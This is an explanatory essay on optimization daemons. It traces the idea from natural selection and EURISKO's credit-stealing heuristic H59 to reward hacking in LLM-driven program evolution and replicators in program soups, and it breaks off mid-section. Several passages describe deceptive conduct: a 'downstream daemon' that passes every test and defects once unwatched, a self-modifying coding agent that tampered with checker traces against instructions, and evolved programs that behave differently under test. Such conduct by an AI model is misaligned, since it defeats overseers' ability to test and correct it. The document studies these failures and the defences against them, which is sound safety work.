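# Optimization daemons: agents that arise unbidden inside large searches and simulations

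## What an optimization daemon is

An optimization daemon is an optimizer that arises inside a process that is optimizing or computing something else, and whose aim differs from that of the process. An optimizer here is a system that searches among options and picks those that rank high by some standard. The term is used in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the ends their designers intend. The concern is that a powerful enough search, or a detailed enough simulation, could produce something that pursues ends nobody gave it, without the people running the process noticing. The standard example comes from biology, and other relevant cases include old computer programs, recent experiments, and thought experiments about machines that do not exist.

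### Natural selection and human beings

Natural selection favours genes that end up in many descendants. Over a few billion years it shaped bodies and nervous systems by that criterion, and in at least one lineage it produced brains that can picture an outcome and work out how to bring it about. People use those brains to pursue other goals, such as good food, friends, sex, respect and sometimes children. Almost nobody wants to raise the frequency of their own gene variants in the population, and a couple who decide against having children are not mistaken about their own goals.

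Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the risks of advanced AI, replied to Steve Jurvetson's *Can friendly AI evolve?*, a blog post about growing intelligence with evolutionary algorithms. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection kept whichever drives happened to correlate with reproduction in our ancestors' environment, and so produced hundreds of separate drives, none of which exactly matches the original criterion. He thought the same would happen in any process that selects its products by how well they correlate with a target, and concluded that evolving a friendly AI "looks impossible". One species is too little evidence for such a general conclusion, but it does show that selection can produce drives that differ from its criterion.

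Limited computing power probably played a part too. A brain would have to do an enormous amount of reasoning to work out what to eat and whom to befriend from the goal of maximizing its genetic fitness. It can get most of the same benefit with much less reasoning if it enjoys tasty food and seeks out allies, at least while the environment stays roughly the same.

Not everyone accepts that humans are a case of failure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that *Homo sapiens* is probably the most successful mammal species ever, that a deeper drive to procreate is still at work in people, and that the brain's safeguards adapted in step with its new mental powers. If success is measured by population, this is hard to dispute. But population size bears on how much harm the divergence has done so far, and leaves open whether people's goals match what natural selection optimizes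 for. Drives that produced descendants for hundreds of thousands of years may stop doing so once contraception is cheap. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) seem to give the example about the right weight in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call it an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

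### Where the term comes from

Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an entry on a reference website that covered AI alignment, gives the usual definition. A daemon appears "when heavy optimization pressure on a system crystallizes it into an optimizer", especially one that is powerful, more powerful than the system that produced it, or misaligned with that system. Under this definition, a daemon's aims typically conflict with those of the system, but they don't have to. Later writers mostly assume a conflict, because a daemon that shared the system's aims would not be a concern.

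Humans are daemons of natural selection in this sense. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with broad human-level abilities or better) that heavily optimizes one of its own internal systems. A daemon arises in that system and takes over the whole machine, and it wants to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. Humans turned out kinder than the process that made them, but according to Arbital this gives little reason to expect a machine's daemons to be kind, because a high degree of intelligence can go with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis). Arbital lists four conditions, any one of which would be enough to prevent daemons.

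The idea of an optimization daemon predates the term. On 31 December 2003 the cryptographer Wei Dai sent a message to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and other far-reaching technology, asking why people do not serve their genes faithfully. Dai has since republished it as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. Dai argued that genes controlled brains through hardwired desires and through philosophies that children absorb early and that justify having offspring. Contraception bypassed the desires. The philosophies, chiefly belief in a God who wants people to be fertile, lost ground to "parasitic memes", ideas that spread well without benefiting the genes. From the printing press onward, such ideas could change faster than genes and their defences could respond. Dai expected a superintelligence to bypass hardwired constraints just as easily, and to find human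 arguments for friendliness just as unconvincing.

The message, the first known statement of the idea, ends with some possible remedies. For instance, if a superintelligence consisted of many internal agents, its designers could try to make the channels between those agents unsuitable for transmitting memes. Dai now thinks the message has aged well except for that last paragraph.

One reader of the republished message objected that rodents also breed less when researchers crowd them together, with no memes involved. If crowding explains falling human birth rates, Dai's account of the mechanism is weaker. The example of humans and natural selection does not depend on that account, because it only requires that human aims differ from the criterion that shaped humans.

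Few people noticed the message in 2003, and Dai forgot it. Dai guesses that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, reinvented the idea around 2016. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the Arbital entry to "probably" 2016 and lists two posts about daemons that Jessica Taylor wrote at MIRI in February 2017.

### Pressure, optimizers and replicators

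Optimization pressure is the degree to which a process keeps candidates that score well on some measure and discards the rest. Bankruptcy puts firms under this pressure because companies that lose money for long enough disappear, whatever their managers believed. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern treats bankruptcy, death and reproductive fitness as slow outer tests that train and constrain a faster inner process, which learns more from each trial but may be misguided. Gwern considers this arrangement useful because the outer test, though crude, is tied to what really happens and can correct the cleverer inner process. The worry about daemons is that this correction may come too late or miss the error.

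Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. A chess program that compares thousands of moves and plays the best one is an optimizer by this definition. A bottle cap isn't, even though it keeps water in the bottle very reliably, because its designer did the search that led to its shape.

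A replicator is a pattern that causes copies of itself to be made, and it need not plan or represent a goal. Viruses are the familiar example. The philosopher Daniel Dennett jokingly describes a virus as "just a string of nucleic acid with attitude", plus a protein overcoat. Its effects lead cells to copy it, which is enough for it to spread.

### Three ways a daemon could arise

The by-products of a search can begin to compete with one another. Many searches keep a large number of parts going at once, such as the genes in a genome or the rules in a program, and judge them indirectly, by the performance of the whole or by an imperfect record of what each part contributed. A part that is good at getting itself kept or copied can then spread without contributing anything. Richard Dawkins's *Viruses of the Mind* gives the example of parasitic DNA. The cell nucleus's fast and accurate machinery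 for duplicating DNA also copies stretches that contribute nothing to the organism, including "jumping genes" that splice themselves into the chromosomes. This kind of competition is called secondary selection. It favours the by-products that are best at steering the search, and it can advance far before anything resembling a goal appears.

A daemon can also be the solution that a search produces. If the best available solution to a problem is a system that does its own searching, a strong enough search may find and keep that system. The human brain arose this way. In machine learning, such a system is called a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained model, such as a neural network, that itself runs an optimization process. It acquires its objective in training, and that objective may differ from the one its programmers used to train it.

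Hubinger and colleagues coined "mesa-optimizer" partly to replace "optimization daemon", a term from discussions about humans and evolution that they thought could mislead because of its anthropomorphic connotations. The new term has largely replaced the old one. In *Mesa-Optimization*, Rice, Bensinger and Bloom list "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizer" as earlier names for the same line of work. But "mesa-optimizer" is narrower, because it refers to the whole trained network, and Hubinger and colleagues explicitly exclude an agent that emerges somewhere inside the network. A parasitic by-product of a search is therefore not a mesa-optimizer, although people have discussed such by-products as daemons.

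Finally, a computation may contain agents because it models a world that has agents in it. An accurate forecast of what a roomful of people will do has to represent those people, and the more detailed the forecast, the more of their reasoning it has to reproduce. Jessica Taylor (2017), in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, gives a more exotic example, in which an agent wants a rocket that can reach Neptune. The agent can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the inhabitants for a design. The aliens may well have their own reasons to supply a rocket that flies, but their design may also covertly serve their values at the expense of the agent's, for instance by including robots that do so.

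Taylor's aliens fit awkwardly under the Arbital definition, since no optimization pressure had to turn them into optimizers. They have aims because the simulation accurately models beings with aims. So limiting the strength of a search, which might prevent daemons that arise the way humans did, does not by itself prevent agents that appear because they are part of what is being simulated.

### Upstream and downstream daemons

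A daemon may have different aims from its host process, meaning the search, training run or simulation in which it arose. In a 2018 comment on one of his own posts, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two reasons why a host might keep such a daemon. Let X be the result the host selects for. An upstream daemon directly optimizes something that tends to lead to X under the conditions of training. A downstream daemon optimizes something that X tends to lead to, such as its own survival, and produces X because it reasons that doing so will serve that aim.

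A person who likes food is an upstream daemon of natural selection. Eating kept our ancestors alive and able to reproduce, but the person wants the food itself. An example of a downstream daemon is an employee who works hard because they want to be promoted and know that their employer selects for hard work.

The two respond very differently to testing. In a town full of cheap sweets, the gap between the food lover's appetite and health soon shows, because the food lover doesn't try to hide it. The ambitious employee does well in every test that might affect the promotion, and the employee's real motive shows only after the promotion or when nobody is checking. Christiano considered upstream daemons much more likely and much easier to deal with, since developers can test a broad range of situations and retrain when something goes wrong. A downstream daemon is an adversary with a motive to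 look for the first chance to defect unnoticed.

Christiano did not claim that the distinction is sharp, and added that people usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. A participant in the same discussion tentatively sketched how that might happen. The host keeps a daemon because pursuing its aim, Y, happens to produce good scores on X. The daemon becomes capable enough to notice that the host is selecting for X, and infers that the host will remove it if the host discovers its real aim. From then on it pursues X deliberately, passes a wide range of tests, and turns to Y after its release. Its aim stays the same throughout, but its understanding of its situation changes. The uncertain step is the daemon's discovery of what the host is selecting for, because it has to work out X from whatever information the host happens to give it.

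Another exchange was about how well such a daemon would perform in the meantime. Suppose the best system without a daemon is right 97% of the time and a daemon could manage 99%. The daemon might deliver 98%, which is still enough to win, and use the remaining 1% of cases for its own purposes, unless rival daemons forced it to do better. The reply was that a downstream daemon would deliver the full 99% until a real opportunity came, because that gives it the best chance of survival. Either way, tougher competition on accuracy improves the work without removing the daemon.

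### Questions to ask of any case

These examples look very different, but it helps to ask the same few questions about each. One is what does the selecting, because a search's official criterion can differ from the one that actually decides which parts survive, as it does with parasitic DNA. Another is what persists. In biology, the gene sequence outlasts every organism that carries it, whereas a simulated alien may last only as long as the simulation runs.

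Write access is the ability of one part of a computation to alter other parts, or the records by which it is judged. The biological cases show that this ability has little to do with intelligence. A jumping gene inserts itself directly into the chromosomes, but humans had no comparable power over their own DNA until they developed genetic engineering. Yudkowsky observed that human attitudes then began to matter for the ultimate fate of DNA.

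Impressive results do not show that a process has an aim. Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, pointed out in another reply to Jurvetson that the biosphere has built molecular machinery, continent-wide arrays of solar collectors and human bodies, yet seems to have no desires, not even for self-preservation.

The last question is whether the system plans. *Optimisation*, a post on selective and predictive optimization, distinguishes processes that improve by discarding failures from systems that work out consequences in advance. A jumping gene is the first kind. It may do a great deal of damage, but it cannot hold back because someone is watching, so a biologist can learn how it behaves elsewhere by studying it in the laboratory. The ambitious employee can hold back while watched, so a good record under observation is much weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

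## EURISKO: a rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University conceived EURISKO, a computer program for making discoveries, in 1976. It could write new rules for itself and change existing ones. Like parasitic DNA, one of the first rules it wrote did well without contributing anything. The rule rose almost to the top of the program's rating scale by entering its own name as a discoverer of other rules' findings.

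### How the program worked

Lenat's earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician), started from set theory and arrived at arithmetic and prime numbers. It relied on a fixed stock of heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme examples of a concept. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that after AM's first 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for numbers, and that a program would have to discover new heuristics to keep making other discoveries.

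Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes the program that came out of this. The program stored each concept as a unit, a record with labelled slots. In the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game Traveller, one slot listed the gun's categories, a slot called MyCreator named the person or rule that had made the unit, and a slot called Worth held a number from 0 to 1000. The energy gun started with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to be immune to it.

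The program worked from agendas, lists of tasks that were each rated according to the reasons for doing them. It took the top task on the current agenda, gathered the heuristics that might help, and applied them until it ran out of time or heuristics. Then it reviewed what had happened. Other things being equal, it gave priority to heuristics with a higher rating, called Worth.

Heuristics were units too, so a heuristic that modified concepts could also modify other heuristics. Lenat gives the example of H12, which the program had often used. Another heuristic was to generalize operators that frequently succeed, so the program loosened H12 by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The new version passed the first, rough test of relevance much more often but was truly relevant no more often. The program deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including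 one against ever replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

EURISKO is best known for designing the fleets that won a national Traveller tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. Lenat let it run overnight and reviewed the results each morning, deleting heuristics that looked wrong and rewarding ones he liked. He attributed about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to the program. Many of its discoveries were loopholes. Under the game's rules, for instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. The program designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat did not mind, because the goal was to win the tournament, not to learn about real naval warfare.

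### A Worth of 999

H59 found a loophole in EURISKO itself. The program had written this heuristic early on, and its Worth quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what made it so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 listed itself as one of the discoverers. In Johnson's slightly different account, the heuristic searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and wrote its name in their MyCreator slots. In both versions, EURISKO rewarded whatever was listed in its records as the source of a valuable find, and H59 got itself listed without finding anything.

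Any check added to EURISKO to prevent this would have been code that the heuristics could change. For example, a check might have compared the names on each conjecture with a log of which heuristics had actually produced it, but the heuristics could have changed the log too. Lenat gives this as the reason the whole class of tricks was so hard to prevent. A heuristic wouldn't have to understand a safeguard to get past it, because the program was constantly trying out changes to its own rules, and a change that happened to disable the safeguard could bring the same undeserved reward.

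Lenat's solution was to set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. This was a retreat from the original design, in which even the program's control loop consisted of units so that the program could improve it. The loss may have been small, since Lenat reports that the program's attempts to modify its control code had always resulted in bugs.

Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and the program should eliminate them. Luckily, this heuristic was itself machine-made and was one of the first that the program eliminated. It might have done far more damage than H59 if it had lasted longer. Rules that lead to their own deletion soon disappear, so a long run can be expected to accumulate rules like H59, which tend to stay because they raise their own ratings.

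The evidence for this is thin. Lenat spends one paragraph on H59, and Johnson's account appeared in a profile based on interviews with Lenat. It may now be possible to check their accounts. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, White_Flame announced the discovery of the long-lost program in a public archive of old Stanford files, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. The repository *EURISKO*, by seveno4, contains a version that runs on a modern revival of the original programming environment. Repeated runs could show whether credit-taking heuristics appear regularly or whether H59 was a fluke.

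### A worked example

A made-up example shows why a rule like H59 rises so fast. Suppose a program has three rules, each with a Worth of 500. In every round, rule A finds three valuable conjectures, rule B finds two, and rule C finds none but adds its name to all five. For each valuable conjecture, the program adds 10 points to the Worth of every rule named on it, up to a maximum Worth of 1000.

| Rule | Conjectures found per round | Points per round | Worth at start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
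|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 30 | 500 | 650 | 800 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 500 | 600 | 700 |
| C | 0 | 50 | 500 | 750 | 1000 |

Rule C gains as much as A and B combined, so it gains faster than either of them, however good they are. It overtakes them even if it starts late. If C first appears after five rounds, when A already has 650 points, it gains 20 points a round on A and leads 900 to 890 eight rounds later.

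Suppose the program divides its running time in proportion to Worth. At the start, each rule gets a third. With the Worths in the last column, C gets 40%, A 32% and B 28%. If A and B make discoveries in proportion to their running time, they find about 4.6 valuable conjectures per round instead of 5. The loss is modest, and it is limited because C has no discoveries to take credit for if A and B stop working.

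Splitting the credit equally would still leave C with the most points. If the rules named on each conjecture shared 10 points, A would get 15 points per round, B 10 and C 25. It would help to measure what the program finds without each rule. Without A, it finds two valuable conjectures per round instead of five, and without C it still finds five. But this test takes a lot of computation, since the program has to be run again for every rule, and it works only if C cannot alter the results.

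### Was H59 a daemon?

H59 was not a daemon, because a daemon has to be an optimizer, and H59 did not search among options or represent a result to bring about. It performed one operation whenever it could, and nothing suggests that it would have stopped if putting its name on conjectures had started to lower its Worth. LessWrong's wiki entry on EURISKO says that some of its heuristics resembled viruses, and that H59's trick caused the program to use it more often. H59 did exploit its host as a virus does, but a virus also replicates, and neither Lenat nor Johnson describes any copies of H59.

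The case might still count in a looser sense. *Demons in Imperfect Search*, an essay about searches that produce agents that undermine them, locates the danger in secondary selection (a later section takes up this idea). A reader of the essay offered EURISKO as an example and then had second thoughts. The reader guessed that if Lenat had let the program run forever, it would have stayed stuck with a heuristic that claimed credit for everything. That would make H59 a "mere" local optimum, a state that no small change improves on although better ones exist elsewhere. Secondary selection would require rival credit-takers, with the better ones displacing the worse, and nobody has reported any.

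This seems right on the evidence, though EURISKO did have the conditions for such a contest. It generated variants of heuristics that had been successful, and by its own records H59 was extremely successful. In the worked example, a variant that erased the other names before adding its own would leave A, B and C with nothing and collect all 50 points. The next step might be a variant that protected its signature from erasure. Lenat intervened before any such contest could be seen, and it might never have happened.

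### Program searches driven by language models

Searches of this general type have become much more powerful now that language models write the new candidates. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built at Google DeepMind. A person supplies a starting program and a scoring function. A language model receives a program from a database, along with other earlier attempts, and proposes changes. The system runs, scores and stores the new program, and promising programs become starting points for further changes. Among other things, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting for 56 years.

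AlphaEvolve separates the evolving code from the scoring much as Lenat's protected level did. Only code blocks the user has marked may change, and the scoring function is outside them. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied the system to 67 mathematical problems, mostly by evolving programs that themselves search. Each program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best mathematical object it finds. These programs are optimizers inside a larger optimization process, but they aren't daemons as long as they search for what the outer search rewards.

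Even a protected scoring function can have flaws that let programs raise their scores without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes it as a frequent failure. An AI critic helped users by looking for known weaknesses before each search began. It caught many, but reward hacks still commonly emerged during the search.

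The clearest measurements come from *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026), which examined 600 logged runs covering three search methods and five tasks. Three of the five scoring functions accepted programs that skipped most of the work. On one task, scheduling 300 transactions, the best program scored five times the baseline but scheduled only three of them. One search method had appeared to beat independent sampling, where the model writes each program from scratch, by a factor of 5.06. Counting only programs that scheduled every transaction reduced the factor to 1.02. Another method's result on the task did not change, because all its winning programs were valid.

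In the worst of these runs, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. The search copied the exploit when it chose high scorers as parents, so no program needed to copy itself or tamper with the program database. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) try to interrupt this process by having a separate AI agent inspect each program that passes the scoring. Any program the agent flags can no longer become a parent.

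Other teams have removed such programs after the fact. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that on one task genuine programs reached a score of about 0.01, while reward hacks typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. Such a cutoff is practical when the best score a genuine program can reach is well known, but it would also discard a real breakthrough. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes two failures in a project on managing a language model's working memory. In both, programs exploited a requirement that the scoring function did not enforce, and the researchers reported an earlier program from the affected run instead of the later, invalid one.

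The closest modern parallel to H59 appeared in a system that, like EURISKO, modifies itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code, tests the new versions and keeps an archive of those that still work. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a standard set of programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. The agents could not change the procedure that maintained the archive and chose which of them to develop further.

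In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to stop the underlying language model from inventing records of using software tools. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not fixed the fault. It had tampered with the traces that the checker relied on, against instructions. The next best agent scored 1.67 and had made real progress. The agents could not change the selection procedure, but they could still game the test because part of the evidence came from code they could edit. Lenat's remedy therefore has to cover the evidence as well as the rules for judging it.

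This kind of gaming occurred more often when the agents could see the checking code. The language model writing the changes may work out what the checker will accept, which would give the search some foresight even if the programs it produces have none. But a search that edits code blindly might also find more exploits when the checking code is exposed, and the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers and concludes that large pretrained models have not solved the problem of gamed objectives and can make it worse.

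Designers now restrict what the model can read as well as what it can change. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends keeping the scoring logic in a file the model cannot read and verifying that the code outside the marked blocks is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future self-modifying systems include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

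## Self-copying programs in random program soups

A program soup is a large collection of short programs, initially random, that a computer joins in pairs and runs. In its simplest form it has no score, whereas EURISKO and AlphaEvolve start from code that people wrote and score what their programs produce. Programs that copy themselves can arise in a soup and fill it. EURISKO's H59 assigned itself credit for discoveries but left no copies of itself.

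### The Computational Life experiment

The best-known soup comes from *Computational Life*, a 2024 paper by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Its programs, called tapes, each start as 64 random bytes, and the standard soup holds 131,072 of them. The computer runs them as programs in BFF, a dialect of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. BFF has instructions for moving two heads along the tape, raising or lowering a byte by one, copying a byte from one head's position to the other's, and looping. Most byte values are not instructions and do nothing. The heads move over the same tape that holds the program, so a program can rewrite itself while it runs.

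In each interaction, the computer picks two tapes at random, joins them end to end, and runs the resulting 128 bytes as a single program, with a step limit in case of an endless loop. Then it cuts the string in the middle and puts both halves back into the soup. It keeps any changes the run made and does not check whether the halves are any good.

A replicator in this language needs little more than a loop that copies a byte and moves both heads forward. If the second head starts exactly 64 bytes ahead of the first, the loop writes the first tape over the second. Suppose every tape interacts once per round, and a perfect replicator overwrites its partner whenever it comes first in the pair, which happens half the time. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 1.5 per round on average, so one copy becomes about 58 after ten rounds and 3,300 after twenty. Growth slows only when copies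 start to meet mostly other copies.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected such takeovers by compressing the soup. Thousands of nearly identical tapes compress much better than random bytes, so the compressed size drops sharply once a replicator spreads. By this measure, a replicator took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of runs. Takeovers also happened without added random mutations, when programs changed only by altering themselves and each other. The researchers presented interaction between programs as an effective way to find replicators.

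### How the first replicator arises

Compression reveals a replicator only after it has spread, so Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a detector in *BFF* that works on a single tape. Their team includes Agüera y Arcas, so the researchers are partly revising their own conclusion.

The detector places a tape next to 64 bytes of random noise and runs the pair. If the tape is a replicator, it should overwrite most of the noise with a copy of itself. The detector moves the copy to the front, adds fresh noise and runs the new pair, continuing for five generations. It repeats this chain several times with different noise, then counts the bytes that come out the same in at least three of the chains. A tape that scores at least 48 out of 64 counts as a replicator. The cutoff is below 64 because many replicators leave some of their partner's bytes in place where those bytes don't matter. It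 is somewhat arbitrary, but Knierim and colleagues report that any value above about 20 gives similar results.

With this detector, the researchers compared the soup to chance. In the soup, the first replicator appeared after 2.5 million interactions on average. Each interaction can change both tapes, so this amounts to 5 million programs tested. For comparison, they generated random tapes, using four ways of drawing the bytes, and tested each tape without letting them interact.

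| Source of the tapes | Programs tested before the first replicator | Compared with the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 | – |
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 | 5.8 times as many |
| Random, with the byte frequencies the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 | about a third as many |
| Random, with each byte having a 50% chance of being an instruction | 450,000 | an eleventh as many |
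| The same, with the value 64 added to the group of instructions | 94,000 | a fifty-third as many |

Knierim and colleagues give a factor of roughly 25 for the last row, but their figures imply 53. The factor of 25 fits the 2.5 million interactions better than the 5 million programs.

Tuning the bytes helps so much because most values do nothing. If ten of the 256 values were instructions, a uniformly random tape would contain two or three instructions, whereas a tape from the 50% distribution contains about 32. The value 64 helps because it makes it easier for the heads to start 64 positions apart, so a copying loop can work without first lining them up.

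Drawing a fresh tape changes far more bytes than an interaction, which alters only 1–2% of them before a takeover, so Knierim and colleagues also tested a slower process in which every byte of every tape mutates with a small probability. With the best distribution and a mutation probability of 1 in 200, the first replicator appeared after 1.9 million programs, well below the soup's 5 million. With uniformly random mutations it took between 200 million and 950 million, depending on the mutation rate. Even with the soup's own byte frequencies it took at least 10 million.

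The result is a little weaker than it first appears, because random mutation beats interaction if someone who knows the language chooses the bytes. But at similar rates of change, the soup did better than mutations drawn from its own byte frequencies, which suggests that interaction contributes something besides a richer mix of bytes. For the question of daemons, which method was fastest matters less than the fact that replicators arose by chance under every byte distribution the researchers tried.

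It is less clear how far the finding extends to other languages. In one BFF variant, a minimal copying program is only four bytes long. Under uniform sampling, each additional byte that must have an exact value makes the expected wait for a copier 256 times longer, so random sampling would be unlikely to produce one in a practical amount of time in a language where copying takes a lot of code.

### Appearance and spread

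The rate in the table implies about 34 replicators among a billion uniformly random tapes. If the tapes never run together, the number will stay at about 34. Chance can produce replicators, but they spread only where programs can write on one another, which is what the discussion of the biological cases calls write access.

Knierim and colleagues separated the two steps more directly by limiting how the soup builds longer strings. They defined a merger as a copy of two or more consecutive bytes that no program had copied together before. Some mergers build on earlier ones, so a string can have a long history of assembly. If an interaction produced a merger with too long a history, the researchers cancelled it and returned both tapes unchanged. Replicators still appeared, and only somewhat more slowly when the limits were tight, but they could no longer take over the soup. This contradicts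 an earlier claim that such limits prevent replicators from emerging.

In the most extreme version, programs could not copy bytes directly and could change them only by adding or subtracting one. Even so, a replicator appeared in 40% of runs within 50 million rounds. Measuring compression alone would have missed these replicators.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) gives a counterexample to the natural expectation that any system capable of universal computation, meaning any computation a computer can do, could also support self-replication. The counterexample is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each update by a fixed rule based on their own state and their neighbours' states. Heads move along the row, reading and writing, and a single head can carry out any computation. But a head halts when it comes close to another head or enters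 a cell that another head has marked. No head can use what another has written, and the paper proves that no active pattern in this automaton can keep multiplying.

The rules of this automaton exist only to block communication, so it does not model any realistic computer. But it shows that even a powerful computation may be unable to host replicators, because limits on which parts can write where can prevent them completely.

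### Avida and Tierra

Biologists have used Avida, a system in which small programs compete and evolve, to count replicators exactly. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (2017), C G, LaBar and colleagues tested all 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions and found 914 that could replicate, about one in 228 million. No shorter program could replicate. Replication is easier in Avida than in BFF in one respect, because Avida has special instructions for allocating memory, copying and dividing. All 914 replicators contained these three instructions.

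Avida also shows that the difficulty of finding one particular replicator is a poor guide to how soon a search will find any replicator. Researchers usually started their populations with a hand-written replicator of 15 instructions. C G and colleagues recall that if this were the only replicator of its length, a thousand processors each testing a million programs per second would need about 50,000 years to find it. But *From Entropy to Information* (2015) reports 58 replicators among a billion random programs of that length, or one in 17 million. At that rate, the same processors would find one in less than a fiftieth of a second.

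The 914 replicators fall into two families that use different instructions to copy themselves, and this difference partly determines what they can evolve into. C G and colleagues evolved ten populations from each replicator in an environment that gave extra processing time to programs that performed logical operations. Only members of one family evolved this ability. Their programs also grew longer, which left more room for new functions.

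Tierra, an older system often cited for its parasites, started with a replicator written by hand, not one that arose by chance. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how Ray released this 80-instruction program into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. According to his page *The Tierran Ancestor*, he designed it only to copy itself. Each program could read and run code anywhere in memory but write only in its own blocks. A single flipped bit could make a program miscalculate its own length and produce 45-instruction offspring that lacked the copying code. These offspring were parasites, which replicated by running a neighbour's copying code. Resistant hosts evolved, and so did hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, the hyper-parasite took control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself. Ray told Messenger, a University of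 Delaware publication, that he had no idea all these types would appear. None of them needed to overwrite other programs, because Tierra gave every program a fresh block of memory for its offspring.

### A soup with problems to solve

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave programs problems to solve, which neither the BFF soup nor Tierra did. Their experiment comes closest to a useful search that breeds replicators. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine language of the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. They divided the programs into 32 groups, called niches, and gave each niche a polynomial to compute, such as 2*n* or *n*³ + *n*² + *n*. The Z80 has no multiply instruction, so programs need loops of additions to compute all but the simplest polynomials.

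In each round, every program has a 1 in 64 chance that one of its bytes mutates. The computer then selects programs and runs each of them alone on three inputs between 0 and 15. The probability that a program then interacts is up to 1 if it gets all three right and 0.3 if it fails. As in BFF, the computer joins the program to a partner, runs the combined 64 bytes for up to 512 instructions, and splits them again. The partner is usually a neighbour in the same niche, but in 5% of cases it can come from anywhere in the population.

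A program that solves its task therefore gets about three times as many chances to interact, but the system never copies it, so it has to fit its own copying code into the same 32 bytes as its solution. Slow programs lose part of the advantage, since the probability of interacting after a correct answer is 1 − 0.3*k*/512, where *k* is the average number of steps used in the test. A program that takes 55 steps interacts with probability 0.97, and one that uses all 512 steps does so with probability 0.7.

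Over a million rounds, replication and problem-solving reliably emerged together, often in the same programs. Along the way, however, the number of solved tasks fell as the first kind of replicator spread. These replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time, using a long chain of "load" and "push" instructions that took up the entire program. A program that could solve its task but not copy itself gained nothing from its extra interactions, and the next replicator it met could erase it.

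Later a more compact kind of replicator took over. It used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and needed as few as four bytes to replicate. The remaining bytes were free for solving the task, and the number of solved tasks recovered and kept growing. When Cicala and colleagues repeated the experiment without tasks, the compact replicators still took over, but more slowly. They also had the advantage that a random mutation was less likely to break them. The pressure to solve tasks seems to have sped up the change rather than caused it.

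In another version, the researchers disabled LDIR and similar instructions, leaving only one that copies a single byte at a time. Programs then evolved their own loop around that instruction. With tasks, these replicators consistently took over, though much more slowly than those using LDIR had. Without tasks, the transition was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

Programs that copied themselves without solving anything lost out where a better program arose, but they never disappeared. Cicala and colleagues report that known types of replicator made up nearly the whole population in every case. In any given run, each of the four cubic polynomials had at most a 7% chance of being solved, so most of the niches assigned to those polynomials must have ended up full of programs that copied themselves without doing the niche's job. Even a niche that counts as solved may contain many of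 these programs, because only 10% of its programs need to give the right answer for every input.

### Different behaviour under test

The penalty for slow programs led most programs to halt once they had an answer. In a minority of runs, though, programs evolved to behave differently in the test than in an interaction. They relied on one of the processor's registers (small storage slots), which always held zero during an interaction but held the input during a test. That input was nonzero 15 times out of 16.

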